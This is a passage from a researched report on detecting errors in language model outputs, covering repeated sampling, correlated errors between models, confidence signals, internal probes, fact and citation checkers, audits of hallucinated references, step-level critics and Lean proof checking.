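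*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's samples strongly agree on a wrong answer. In data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who took 50 samples per question, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of its GPQA Diamond results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The participants did not record the exact model version, but in a rerun with a known version, GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, without being more accurate. Some of the answer keys may also have been wrong.

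A more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, though that test had only 48 questions and ten samples of each. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. These rates are for hard questions, and users should expect fewer confident errors on easier ones.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and the model gave the same answer across orders on only 35% of questions. Anyone who repeatedly samples answers to a multiple-choice question should therefore shuffle the options between runs.

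A model can give a false answer with high certainty even when it has the right one stored. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations about facts that the models had stored, and found that between 9% and 43% of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes, but different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies.

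Different models also tend to make the same errors in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

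Agreement between two models is less reliable when their errors are correlated, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, so about 2% of their shared answers are wrong. Now suppose they both fail on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. They then agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time, so about 9% of their shared answers are wrong.

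Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, are more optimistic about a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama, a much larger model than Qwen, may have correctly answered many of the questions Qwen got wrong. Tan and colleagues also excluded errors that Llama made in only some samples. A second model is therefore a useful source of disagreement, but its agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

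When the models disagree, someone still has to decide which answer to accept. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts the wrong answers that a change corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong. In tests of three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, using another model's answers could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

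### Stated confidence and word probabilities

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation than repeated sampling. A user can ask for a number from 0 to 100. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can instead ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of the word "True".

Ding compared both measures with self-consistency for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA Diamond questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True". With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance. The software could extract usable numbers for stated confidence on only 39 of the 50 questions. On questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, it could do so for only three out of 50, and the stated confidence stayed close to 92% throughout.

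Written reasoning can inflate stated confidence. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to reason in steps, it named sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia as the basis for a wrong answer. Its stated certainty could rise from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still revealed some uncertainty, since the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

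Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors in 768 combinations of model, task, prompt and marking method. Step-by-step prompting generally made the models more accurate, but it lowered the detectors' AUROC in 440 of the combinations (57%). In a pilot test on the MMLU exam questions, it raised the accuracy of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 55% to 77%, but lowered the AUROC of the model's own answer probabilities from 0.72 to 0.64.

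They conclude that methods based on self-evaluation suffer most and those based on consistency hold up better. The counts only partly support this. A version of SelfCheckGPT that asks a model to judge consistency got worse in 68 of its 96 combinations. The version based on contradiction got worse in 56, and a detector that uses the model's internal attention scores got worse in 41. The counts also don't show the size of each change. All the models were open ones from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

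Bahuguna's data suggest why doubt is hard to detect once a model has written out its reasoning. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen2.5-7B typically gave its chosen letter a probability at least 700 million times that of the next option. By the time the model writes the letter, the preceding text has almost determined the choice, so the probability measures how well the letter fits the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is correct. Averaging uncertainty over the whole response doesn't help either, because most of its roughly 600 tokens are ordinary words that are easy to predict.

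Althoubi tested seven ways to combine the methods by giving confident samples more votes. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none reliably beat an ordinary majority vote, and weighting rarely changed the winning answer. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer indicated a correct answer with thinking off but an error with thinking on, so a scheme tuned in one setting could reduce accuracy in the other.

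### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is wrong. Developers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that studies with simple linear probes have found information about correctness in specific layers of reasoning models.

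Tan and colleagues tested whether probes can detect the errors that sampling misses. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
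| Probability of "True" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions (TriviaQA) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect the errors in the last column, because the researchers chose errors that had the same meaning in every sample. Every other detector also did worse on these errors, which is the more informative result. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

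Probes lose some accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Across four models, training a probe on one of the two question sets and testing it on the other lowered its accuracy on repeated errors by 0 to 12 percentage points. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so a probe might lose more accuracy on contracts or patient records.

The second model in the table read the first model's answer rather than answering the question itself, and a probe examined the second model's activations. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen itself. Developers could use this method to check hosted models whose activations they cannot see, by feeding the hosted model's answers to an open one. The probe still needs marked examples for training, and Llama's advantage may come partly from knowing more of the answers.

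A streaming detector scores text as the model writes it, so the system can stop or redo a step before later steps reuse it. Yu and colleagues note that when a system both detects and repairs errors during writing, it is hard to judge the detector separately from the repair. They also warn that internal signals often depend on the model version, so a developer should retest a probe after every update. If a provider runs such a monitor on a hosted model, outsiders may be unable to inspect it. A probe that correctly flags "five years" still cannot supply the correct figure, six.

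### How many samples to take, and what they cost

If an alternative answer appears in a share *q* of a model's samples, the chance that it appears in none of *k* samples is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For an answer that appears 20% of the time, that chance is 33% with five samples, 11% with ten and about 1% with 20. For one that appears 5% of the time, it is 60% with ten samples.

Three to five samples are enough to expose a badly unstable answer. Ten, the number Farquhar and colleagues used, is reasonable for an important fact. Ten identical answers show, at the 95% confidence level, that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time. More identical answers would raise that figure but would not test whether the answer is true.

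A system can also stop sampling once a consensus forms. In a simulation on stored samples, Ding found that this used an average of about 20 samples instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

| Method | Access needed | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers | One full run for each extra sample |
| SelfCheckGPT | Full text of the answers | Extra runs, plus a comparison of each sentence with each sample |
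| Semantic entropy | Text of the answers; probabilities are optional | About ten runs, plus up to 45 comparisons between pairs of answers |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few words or one short call |
| Word probabilities | Probabilities from the provider or an open model | Almost none |
| Internal probe | Activations and marked training examples | Little, once trained |
| Second model | Another model | At least one run of that model |

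Running a reasoning model repeatedly takes a lot of compute because its reasoning chains are long. Sampling answers only to short, separate questions about the key facts takes less compute, but doesn't test the inferences between those facts.

### Acting on disagreement and agreement

Disagreement between samples is a reason to look the fact up. The user should first check that the samples conflict and do not just differ in detail, as when one gives a full date and another only the year. Sometimes the question is ambiguous, and the user should clarify it. For example, "When does time run out?" has two answers if the contract and the statute set different periods. Choosing the majority answer without looking further is reasonable only when a mistake would do little harm.

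Agreement between repeated answers is a reason to check other claims first, but a fact on which an important decision depends still needs to be verified. Agreement is somewhat more informative if it persists after rewording the question, removing a premise the user supplied or asking a different model, because an error caused by the original wording, premise or model is less likely to recur.

An organisation that tests a model on its own past cases can also measure how often the model is wrong when all its sampled answers agree. If the model gives unanimous answers to 150 past questions and nine of them are wrong, the error rate for unanimous answers is about 6%. That figure applies only to similar questions, with the same model and the same number of samples.

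## Checking facts and citations against sources

Checking a model's claims against sources can catch errors that the model repeats in every sample, which consistency tests miss, and it also supplies the right answer. It is slower than sampling because a person or a program has to find the right document and read it.

### From a sentence to single claims

A checker splits the text into single claims, finds the evidence for each, decides whether it supports the claim, and traces what depended on the claims that fail. Splitting is necessary because one sentence often mixes true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

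Suppose a model writes this about the defective machine: "The seller delivered on 10 March 2019 and, since *Harlow v Dent* (2016) confirms that the five-year period runs from delivery, the claim expired on 10 March 2024." *Harlow v Dent* is invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The seller delivered on 10 March 2019 | Signed delivery note | Supported |
| The period is five years | The statute, which allows six | Unsupported |
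| *Harlow v Dent* is a 2016 case | Nothing in the one database searched | Unknown |
| The case held that time runs from delivery | No judgment to read | Unknown |
| The claim expired on 10 March 2024 | Depends on the period | Work out again |

The delivery date does not change, but the expiry date was based on the false period and must be corrected to 10 March 2025. The checker can remove the citation to the case, because the statute itself gives the starting point.

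Each claim has to make sense on its own, because a checker can't search for "it runs from delivery" without knowing what "it" refers to. Software does most of the work of splitting text into claims well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 automatically split claims, in which one misstated the original text and three claims were missing. More often, a claim did not make sense on its own. In health research, splitting can also turn a hedged finding into a definite one or leave out the size of an effect, according to *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026). If "may slightly reduce" becomes "reduces", the checker tests a stronger claim than the model made.

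### When no evidence turns up

If a search finds nothing about a claim, a checker should mark the claim as unknown, not as supported. Sources seldom contradict invented facts directly. No website states that the made-up case *Harlow v Dent* doesn't exist, because nobody has heard of it. A checker that rejects only contradicted claims will therefore pass most invented ones.

A checker that counts claims with no evidence either way as supported would give higher scores as its search got worse. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported, 5 are contradicted and 15 have no evidence either way. Counting those 15 as supported raises the score from 80% to 95%. If the search found nothing at all, the score would be 100%.

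Published systems tend to apply the strict rule. *VeriGraph* (2026) instructs the judging model to withhold the label "supported" if the evidence is missing, unrelated, contradictory or too weak. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims separately and counts none of them as supported. Separate labels are useful because a false claim needs correcting, while an unverifiable one needs a better search or has to be removed.

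### What automated checkers do, and how well

Min and colleagues' measure, FActScore, is the share of a text's facts that a chosen source supports. People checked model-written biographies of 183 individuals against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 58%, with much lower scores for rarely mentioned individuals. An automated version came within 2% of the human scores. This is weak evidence that any single verdict is right, because the scores average over many facts and wrongly passed facts can offset wrongly failed ones. The score also doesn't account for omissions, and it gives a middle name the same weight as a dose.

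SAFE replaced Wikipedia with web search in 2024, and VeriScore, FIRE and VeriFastScore followed. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared all five with its own system on long answers that people had labelled. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

| System | How it checks | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
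|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each fact against a fixed source | 65 | 47% |
| SAFE | Each fact by web search | 62 | 66% |
| VeriScore | The same, leaving out opinions and other uncheckable statements | 61 | 50% |
| FIRE | Searches repeatedly until it can decide | 69 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | Searches sentence by sentence, then one trained model extracts and judges the claims | 65 | 36% |
| EAVer | Groups related claims and searches only when unsure | 74 | 36% |

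Even the two most cautious systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, without search, accepted 42%, a smaller share than four of the five older systems did. EAVer's developers made the comparison, which scores only claims that match one on a reference list. The results for FActScore and FIRE are less certain because they split the text into claims quite differently from that list.

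*MiniCheck* (2024) covers a narrower task, deciding whether a given document supports a given sentence. To create training data, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim could be confirmed only by combining two sentences. They then removed one of the two, so that the document no longer supported the claim. The trained model, with 770 million parameters, reached 74.7% balanced accuracy, against 75.3% for GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

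Splitting sentences into facts gave no clear benefit at this stage. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Splitting may still be needed to find the documents, and it shows the user which part of a sentence failed the check.

Progress since then has been slow. On an enlarged version of the same benchmark, a later 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scores 77.4%, and *ThinknCheck* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model that reasons before it decides, scores 78.1%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5% for their own system in *GauntletScore*, matching the best model on the public leaderboard. Their system sends each claim to several models from different companies and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

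Two of those models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. When both were highly confident that the document supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this applied to only a fifth of the claims. It is therefore reasonable to check those claims last. Scores also depend heavily on the material. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored exactly 50% on a set of scientific claims, no better than chance, so an organisation should test a checker on its own documents before relying on it.

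### Retrieving documents before the model answers

A developer can also give the model the source before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Li and colleagues point out that developers can update the collection without retraining the model, and that readers can trace an answer back to the retrieved passages.

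A model has fewer facts to invent when the prompt supplies them. In Min and colleagues' study, annotators marked about 32% of ChatGPT's facts as unsupported, compared with 12% for PerplexityAI, which searched the web first, though the two systems may have differed in other ways. Another 16% of PerplexityAI's facts were irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results, and its overall score was only 71.5%.

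Many of the remaining errors were misreadings. Of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI that the researchers examined, 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. In one, PerplexityAI changed a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher of the Year".

Newer models still do this. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's October 2026 leaderboard, which tests models on summarising a document they are given. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, worse than the 7.0% of the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Argon's rate on Artificial Analysis' test of recalled facts was only 4%. Although the two tests' rates have different denominators, a model that seldom guesses from memory can evidently still add things to a text it is given.

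Retrieval can also bring back the wrong document. A model that accurately reports a repealed version of the statute still gives the wrong period. The user should open the source passage for each important claim and check the claim's names, numbers, dates and qualifying words against it.

### Three questions about a citation

A citation deserves three separate checks:

- Does the source exist? A search for the title or the DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) usually settles this, as the court's own record does for a case. The authors, year and place of publication should match too, since a real DOI can belong to a different paper.
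- Does the source support the claim? Someone has to read the relevant passage. A real paper on limitation periods may contain nothing about defective machines.
- Is the source still valid? A journal may have retracted the paper, a legislature may have amended the statute, or a higher court may have overruled the case. An article that correctly gave a five-year period in 2012 is no help if the law changed in 2015.

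Most of the new tools check whether a cited source exists. *MuninAI* (2026) describes one framework, CiteTracer, that distinguishes this from whether the source supports the claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) think real sources cited for claims they do not make are more common than invented sources, and harder to detect. A source can also become invalid after a researcher has carefully checked it. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a researcher who cites a paper that looks sound, but the journal later retracts it because the paper's own references were fabricated. By then the researcher may have built on its claims.

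### Why most flags can be false alarms

Take a publisher that checks 1,000 citations, 20 of them fabricated. The checker catches 95% of fabricated citations (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It flags 19 of the 20 fabricated citations and 49 of the 980 genuine ones. That makes 68 flags, of which only 19, or 28%, are right. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of fabricated citations, the share of flags that are right is

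*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 200 of the 1,000 citations were fabricated, the same checker would raise 230 flags, and 83% of them would be correct. A flag is therefore much more likely to be correct on a list produced by a chatbot than on the references of a published paper. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they gave.

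*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured these rates for real checkers on 2,526 references, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of fault. False-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The benchmark covers only bibliographic details, so it does not test whether a source supports a claim. The table applies some of the results to 1,000 citations, 20 of them fabricated.

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
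|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 59 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 169 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 97% | 48% | 488 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 706 | 3% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the false-alarm rates are also unstable. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7% in May and 15% in September on the same references. Rewording the prompt changed some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, since models tend to flag references they do not recognise.

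Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a database look-up tool more than tripled its false-alarm rate. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some genuine papers. This is the opposite mistake to counting "unknown" as supported. Absence from one database is a reason to search another, and Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record.

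The researchers also tried a program that uses fixed rules to decide the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the program caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. If 20 in 1,000 citations were fabricated, about 35% of its flags would be right. The researchers treat the result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

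Other tests found the same problem. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, the researchers could confirm 30 of 464 candidate references as hallucinated. A flag can amount to an accusation against a named author, so a person should check the reference before anyone acts on the flag.

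### An audit of 111 million references

False alarms are also why nobody can measure invented citations by simply counting the references that a search fails to find. Zhao and colleagues' audit, released in May 2026, covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers:

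1. Looked up each title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large bibliographic databases, allowing for small differences in spelling.
2. Used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and to extract badly parsed titles again. This left 1.54% of references unmatched.
3. Searched Google Scholar for the rest.
4. Compared the share still unmatched each month with the share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while holding the mix of cited venues constant.

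They count only the excess over that baseline as hallucinated, assuming that ordinary errors and gaps in the databases stayed about the same. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total for 2025 is an estimated 146,932 invented citations.

If 0.3% of references were invented, only about 5% of the flags from the checker in the worked example would be right. Subtracting a baseline avoids that problem when estimating the total, but it cannot identify which references are invented. To test the estimate, reviewers searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share they judged non-existent broadly agreed with it.

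The total is less certain than its precision suggests. The data end in August 2025, and Zhao and colleagues projected the remaining months by assuming exponential growth. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August count, but the researchers examined only a 10% sample of its recent papers. They also excluded the 18.2% of references that had no title. Because the method checks only titles, it misses references that give a real title with invented authors, and real papers cited for something they do not contain. The researchers consider their total conservative for such reasons. The timing and the higher rates in papers that show signs of AI writing suggest that language models are a major cause, but do not prove that a model produced any particular citation.

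A separate audit of PubMed Central, published as a letter in *The Lancet*, found far fewer fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 277 had a fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit confirmed only a few thousand fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%, dozens of times below Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive. The *Lancet* figure covers January 2023 to February 2026, including early months when fabrications were rarer, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is for August 2025 alone. According to Badalova and Mayr, the *Lancet* audit also checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it missed invented references without one, and it counted a reference as fabricated only if its details didn't match and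 no major database contained its title. Both audits found that fabrications rose sharply from mid-2024, but they differ on how common they are.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the published article. Google Scholar lists some of the invented works as citations because other papers refer to them. The audit therefore accepted such an entry only if it had at least three mentions, though three authors may have copied the same mistake. Someone checking a single reference should find the paper itself, not just a record that others have cited it.

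## Checking whether each step follows

Checking sources can show whether the facts in a chain are true, but an invalid step can still lead from true facts to a false conclusion. To check the inferences, someone has to find the first error, work out which later steps depend on it, and redo those steps. People can do this by hand or with the help of software, but a language model's assessment of a step is much weaker evidence than a calculation or a formal proof.

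### Finding the first error and what depended on it

The checker takes the steps in order, notes which earlier statements each one uses, and decides whether it follows from them. The first step that doesn't follow, or that brings in a false fact, is the first error. The checker then determines whether each later step would still hold without the faulty statement. Any step that wouldn't is error reuse and needs redoing.

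Yu and colleagues apply this to two real chains from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 1,000 expert-annotated chains. In the first chain, the model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The usual method is to replace each number with its remainder and multiply those. Since 1024 is 31 × 33 + 1, its remainder is 1, but in step 3 the model writes 29. It writes three more wrong remainders, multiplies the wrong values and answers 27. The correct remainders are 1, 24, 27 and 30, which give an answer of 3.

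The 29 is the first error, and the later products reuse it. Correcting it alone may not be enough. If it had been the only mistake, the chain would have ended in 21, so the other wrong remainders must have affected the answer too. You can't find these errors by comparing the answer with the trace, because the trace does lead to 27.

The problem in the second chain is to find which of three conditions are enough to identify a two-digit number. Condition I gives the sum of the digits. Conditions II and III each specify only that the first digit is one more than the second. In steps 2 to 7, the model correctly shows that I and II together give 43, as do I and III. In step 8, it wrongly concludes that II and III are also enough, although nine numbers, including 10, 21 and 32, satisfy both.

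No later step uses that conclusion, so there is no error reuse. But the model then picks option C instead of the correct option, E, contradicting its own valid results from steps 2 to 7. Correcting step 8 would leave this second fault, because the model would still have to compare the options with what it had shown.

People do not always agree on where a chain first goes wrong. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory independently annotated 48 chains containing 334 steps. They agreed on the location of the first error, or that there was none, in 41 chains (85%), and in 40 of those they also agreed on its type. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for error reuse. They agreed completely on whether the answer contradicted the trace, though only four chains had that fault.

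The annotators received the chains already divided into steps, which made it easier for them to agree. If one person treats two calculations as a single step and another separates them, they can report different locations for the same mistake. Also, if nobody can verify step 2, an error confirmed in step 4 may not be the first in the chain.

A checker who saw only the first chain's answer, or a summary without the individual remainders, could not find the 29. But Yu and colleagues point out that the checker could still work out the remainder from the question, get 3 and reject 27.

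### Models that judge steps

A process reward model automates the search for the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes one as a classifier that reads the question and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that those steps contain an error. The first step at which this probability passes a chosen threshold is the suspected first error. Suppose the probabilities after the five steps of the limitation chain are 0.02, 0.71, 0.74, 0.93 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the suspected first error is step 2, where the model invented the five-year period, but with a threshold of 0.8 it is step 4, where the model miscounted.

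Under this definition, every continuation of a faulty chain counts as faulty, even if a later step is sound and doesn't depend on the error. The model therefore shows where to start correcting the chain, but not which later steps can be kept.

Developers trained most process reward models on mathematics. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several generalised poorly to harder mathematics problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of first-error detection in logic and science, identifies only two open process reward models trained exclusively on other kinds of reasoning. Anyone who wants to use a process reward model on contracts or patient records would first have to test it on them.

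The alternative is a critic, a general language model instructed to find the first error. It can also explain its verdict, so a person can check the explanation. According to *ExComm* (2026), critics based on models such as o1-mini agreed well with human annotators in mathematics, even with simple prompts. The critic in *ExComm* also reports whether a later step recovered from the error.

Those mathematics results come from ProcessBench, a 2025 benchmark of 3,400 chains in which experts marked the first error, if any. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on chains with an error and accuracy on sound chains. A checker that approves every chain scores zero, and one that locates 60% of first errors and passes 90% of sound chains scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 72%.

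Checking an agent's steps is harder. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models judged 1,000 recorded runs of agents that searched the web, called software tools or served simulated customers. People had labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and two annotators gave the same label 89.1% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

| Model judging the steps | Steps labelled correctly | First error correctly identified |
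|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The last column overstates how well the models find errors, because it also counts error-free runs that the model rightly passed. A checker that approved every step would get credit for all of those runs. Even the best model may therefore have located fewer than two-thirds of the errors. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined more closely tended to call steps correct. Newer models may do better, but these scores are a reason to test a critic before relying on its approval.

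On the longest quarter of runs in each set of tasks, the share of steps that models labelled correctly fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and their accuracy on the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash lost relatively little accuracy on these runs, but only with thinking on. Critics are therefore least reliable on long runs, which are also the hardest for a person to read.

Even an imperfect critic can help choose among several attempts. Fan and colleagues had models pick the best of eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of research questions. A majority vote was right on 49.1% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking, picked a right answer on 56.6% when it judged whether each whole run had succeeded, and on 64.2% when it also used its labels for individual steps. The percentages are consistent with only 53 tasks, in which case using the step labels led to four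 more right answers.

The researchers had told the judge to count a step as wrong if it depended on a wrong step. Without that rule, the 64.2% result fell to 50.9%. Gemini 3 Flash also did worse without the rule, while the non-thinking DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better. Tracing which steps depend on an error seems to help if the judge can do it reliably.

### Running the calculation as code

Code can check arithmetic, so there is no need to ask another model. A one-line program returns 1 as the remainder of 1024 divided by 33, and another returns 3 for the whole product. Code can also refute some claims that look like pure logic. For example, a program can test step 8 of the second chain by listing every two-digit number that satisfies conditions II and III. It finds nine, so the conditions do not identify a single number.

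A program will usually return a wrong result if its inputs are wrong. If a model writes code to calculate the limitation date and wrongly sets the period to five years, the code will correctly add five years and return the wrong date. The user should check that each number in the program comes from the question or a source, and that the program calculates what the step claims.

Programs that people will use again need more than one test. A deadline calculator, for example, may handle March correctly but fail on 29 February. Yu and colleagues cite EvalPlus, a benchmark that added tests to existing programming tasks. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the added ones.

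### How a proof checker works

A proof assistant such as Lean can help prove a claim about infinitely many cases, which trying examples cannot do. Someone must state the claim in Lean's formal language and supply a proof. The statement lists the variables, the premises and the conclusion, as in "for all real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *a* > *c*". Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every inference follows the rules of Lean's logic.

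*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible outcomes for a formal statement. If a prover, which may itself be a language model, finds a proof that the kernel accepts, the statement is true. If it proves the negation, usually by finding a counterexample, the statement is false. If it does neither, the question remains open. The claim in step 8 becomes "any two numbers that satisfy II and III are equal", and the pair 43 and 54 is a counterexample.

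The prover does not have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, even if a language model submits thousands of them. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 without following every line or knowing how the AI found them. A critic does not provide the same guarantee, because it can approve an invalid step.

### When the formal statement is not the one intended

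A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means the same as the original sentence. Another language model usually does the translation, which is called autoformalisation. Cornish and colleagues define two translation errors that a proof assistant can expose: error induction, where a sound step becomes a false formal statement, and silent correction, where an unsound step becomes a true one. Silent correction is more dangerous when checking reasoning, because the proof checker then accepts a step that was wrong.

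In one of their examples, a problem stated that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers made the next step false by changing a number in it from 45 to 51. Kimina, a model specialised in this kind of translation, had correctly declared *x* a real number in the original version, but it declared *x* a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises contradicted each other. Any statement can be proved from contradictory premises, including the false step.

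The researchers measured such errors using 12,784 steps from ProcessBench chains in which experts had found no errors. A language model altered each step to make it invalid. Eight translators then turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. A panel of three models judged that 97.8% of the alterations made the step invalid, and people who checked 219 of the alterations largely agreed.

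The researchers combined the failures into a minimum rate of unfaithful translation:

½ × (share of sound steps refuted) + ½ × (share of altered steps proved) + (share of all inputs with no usable output)

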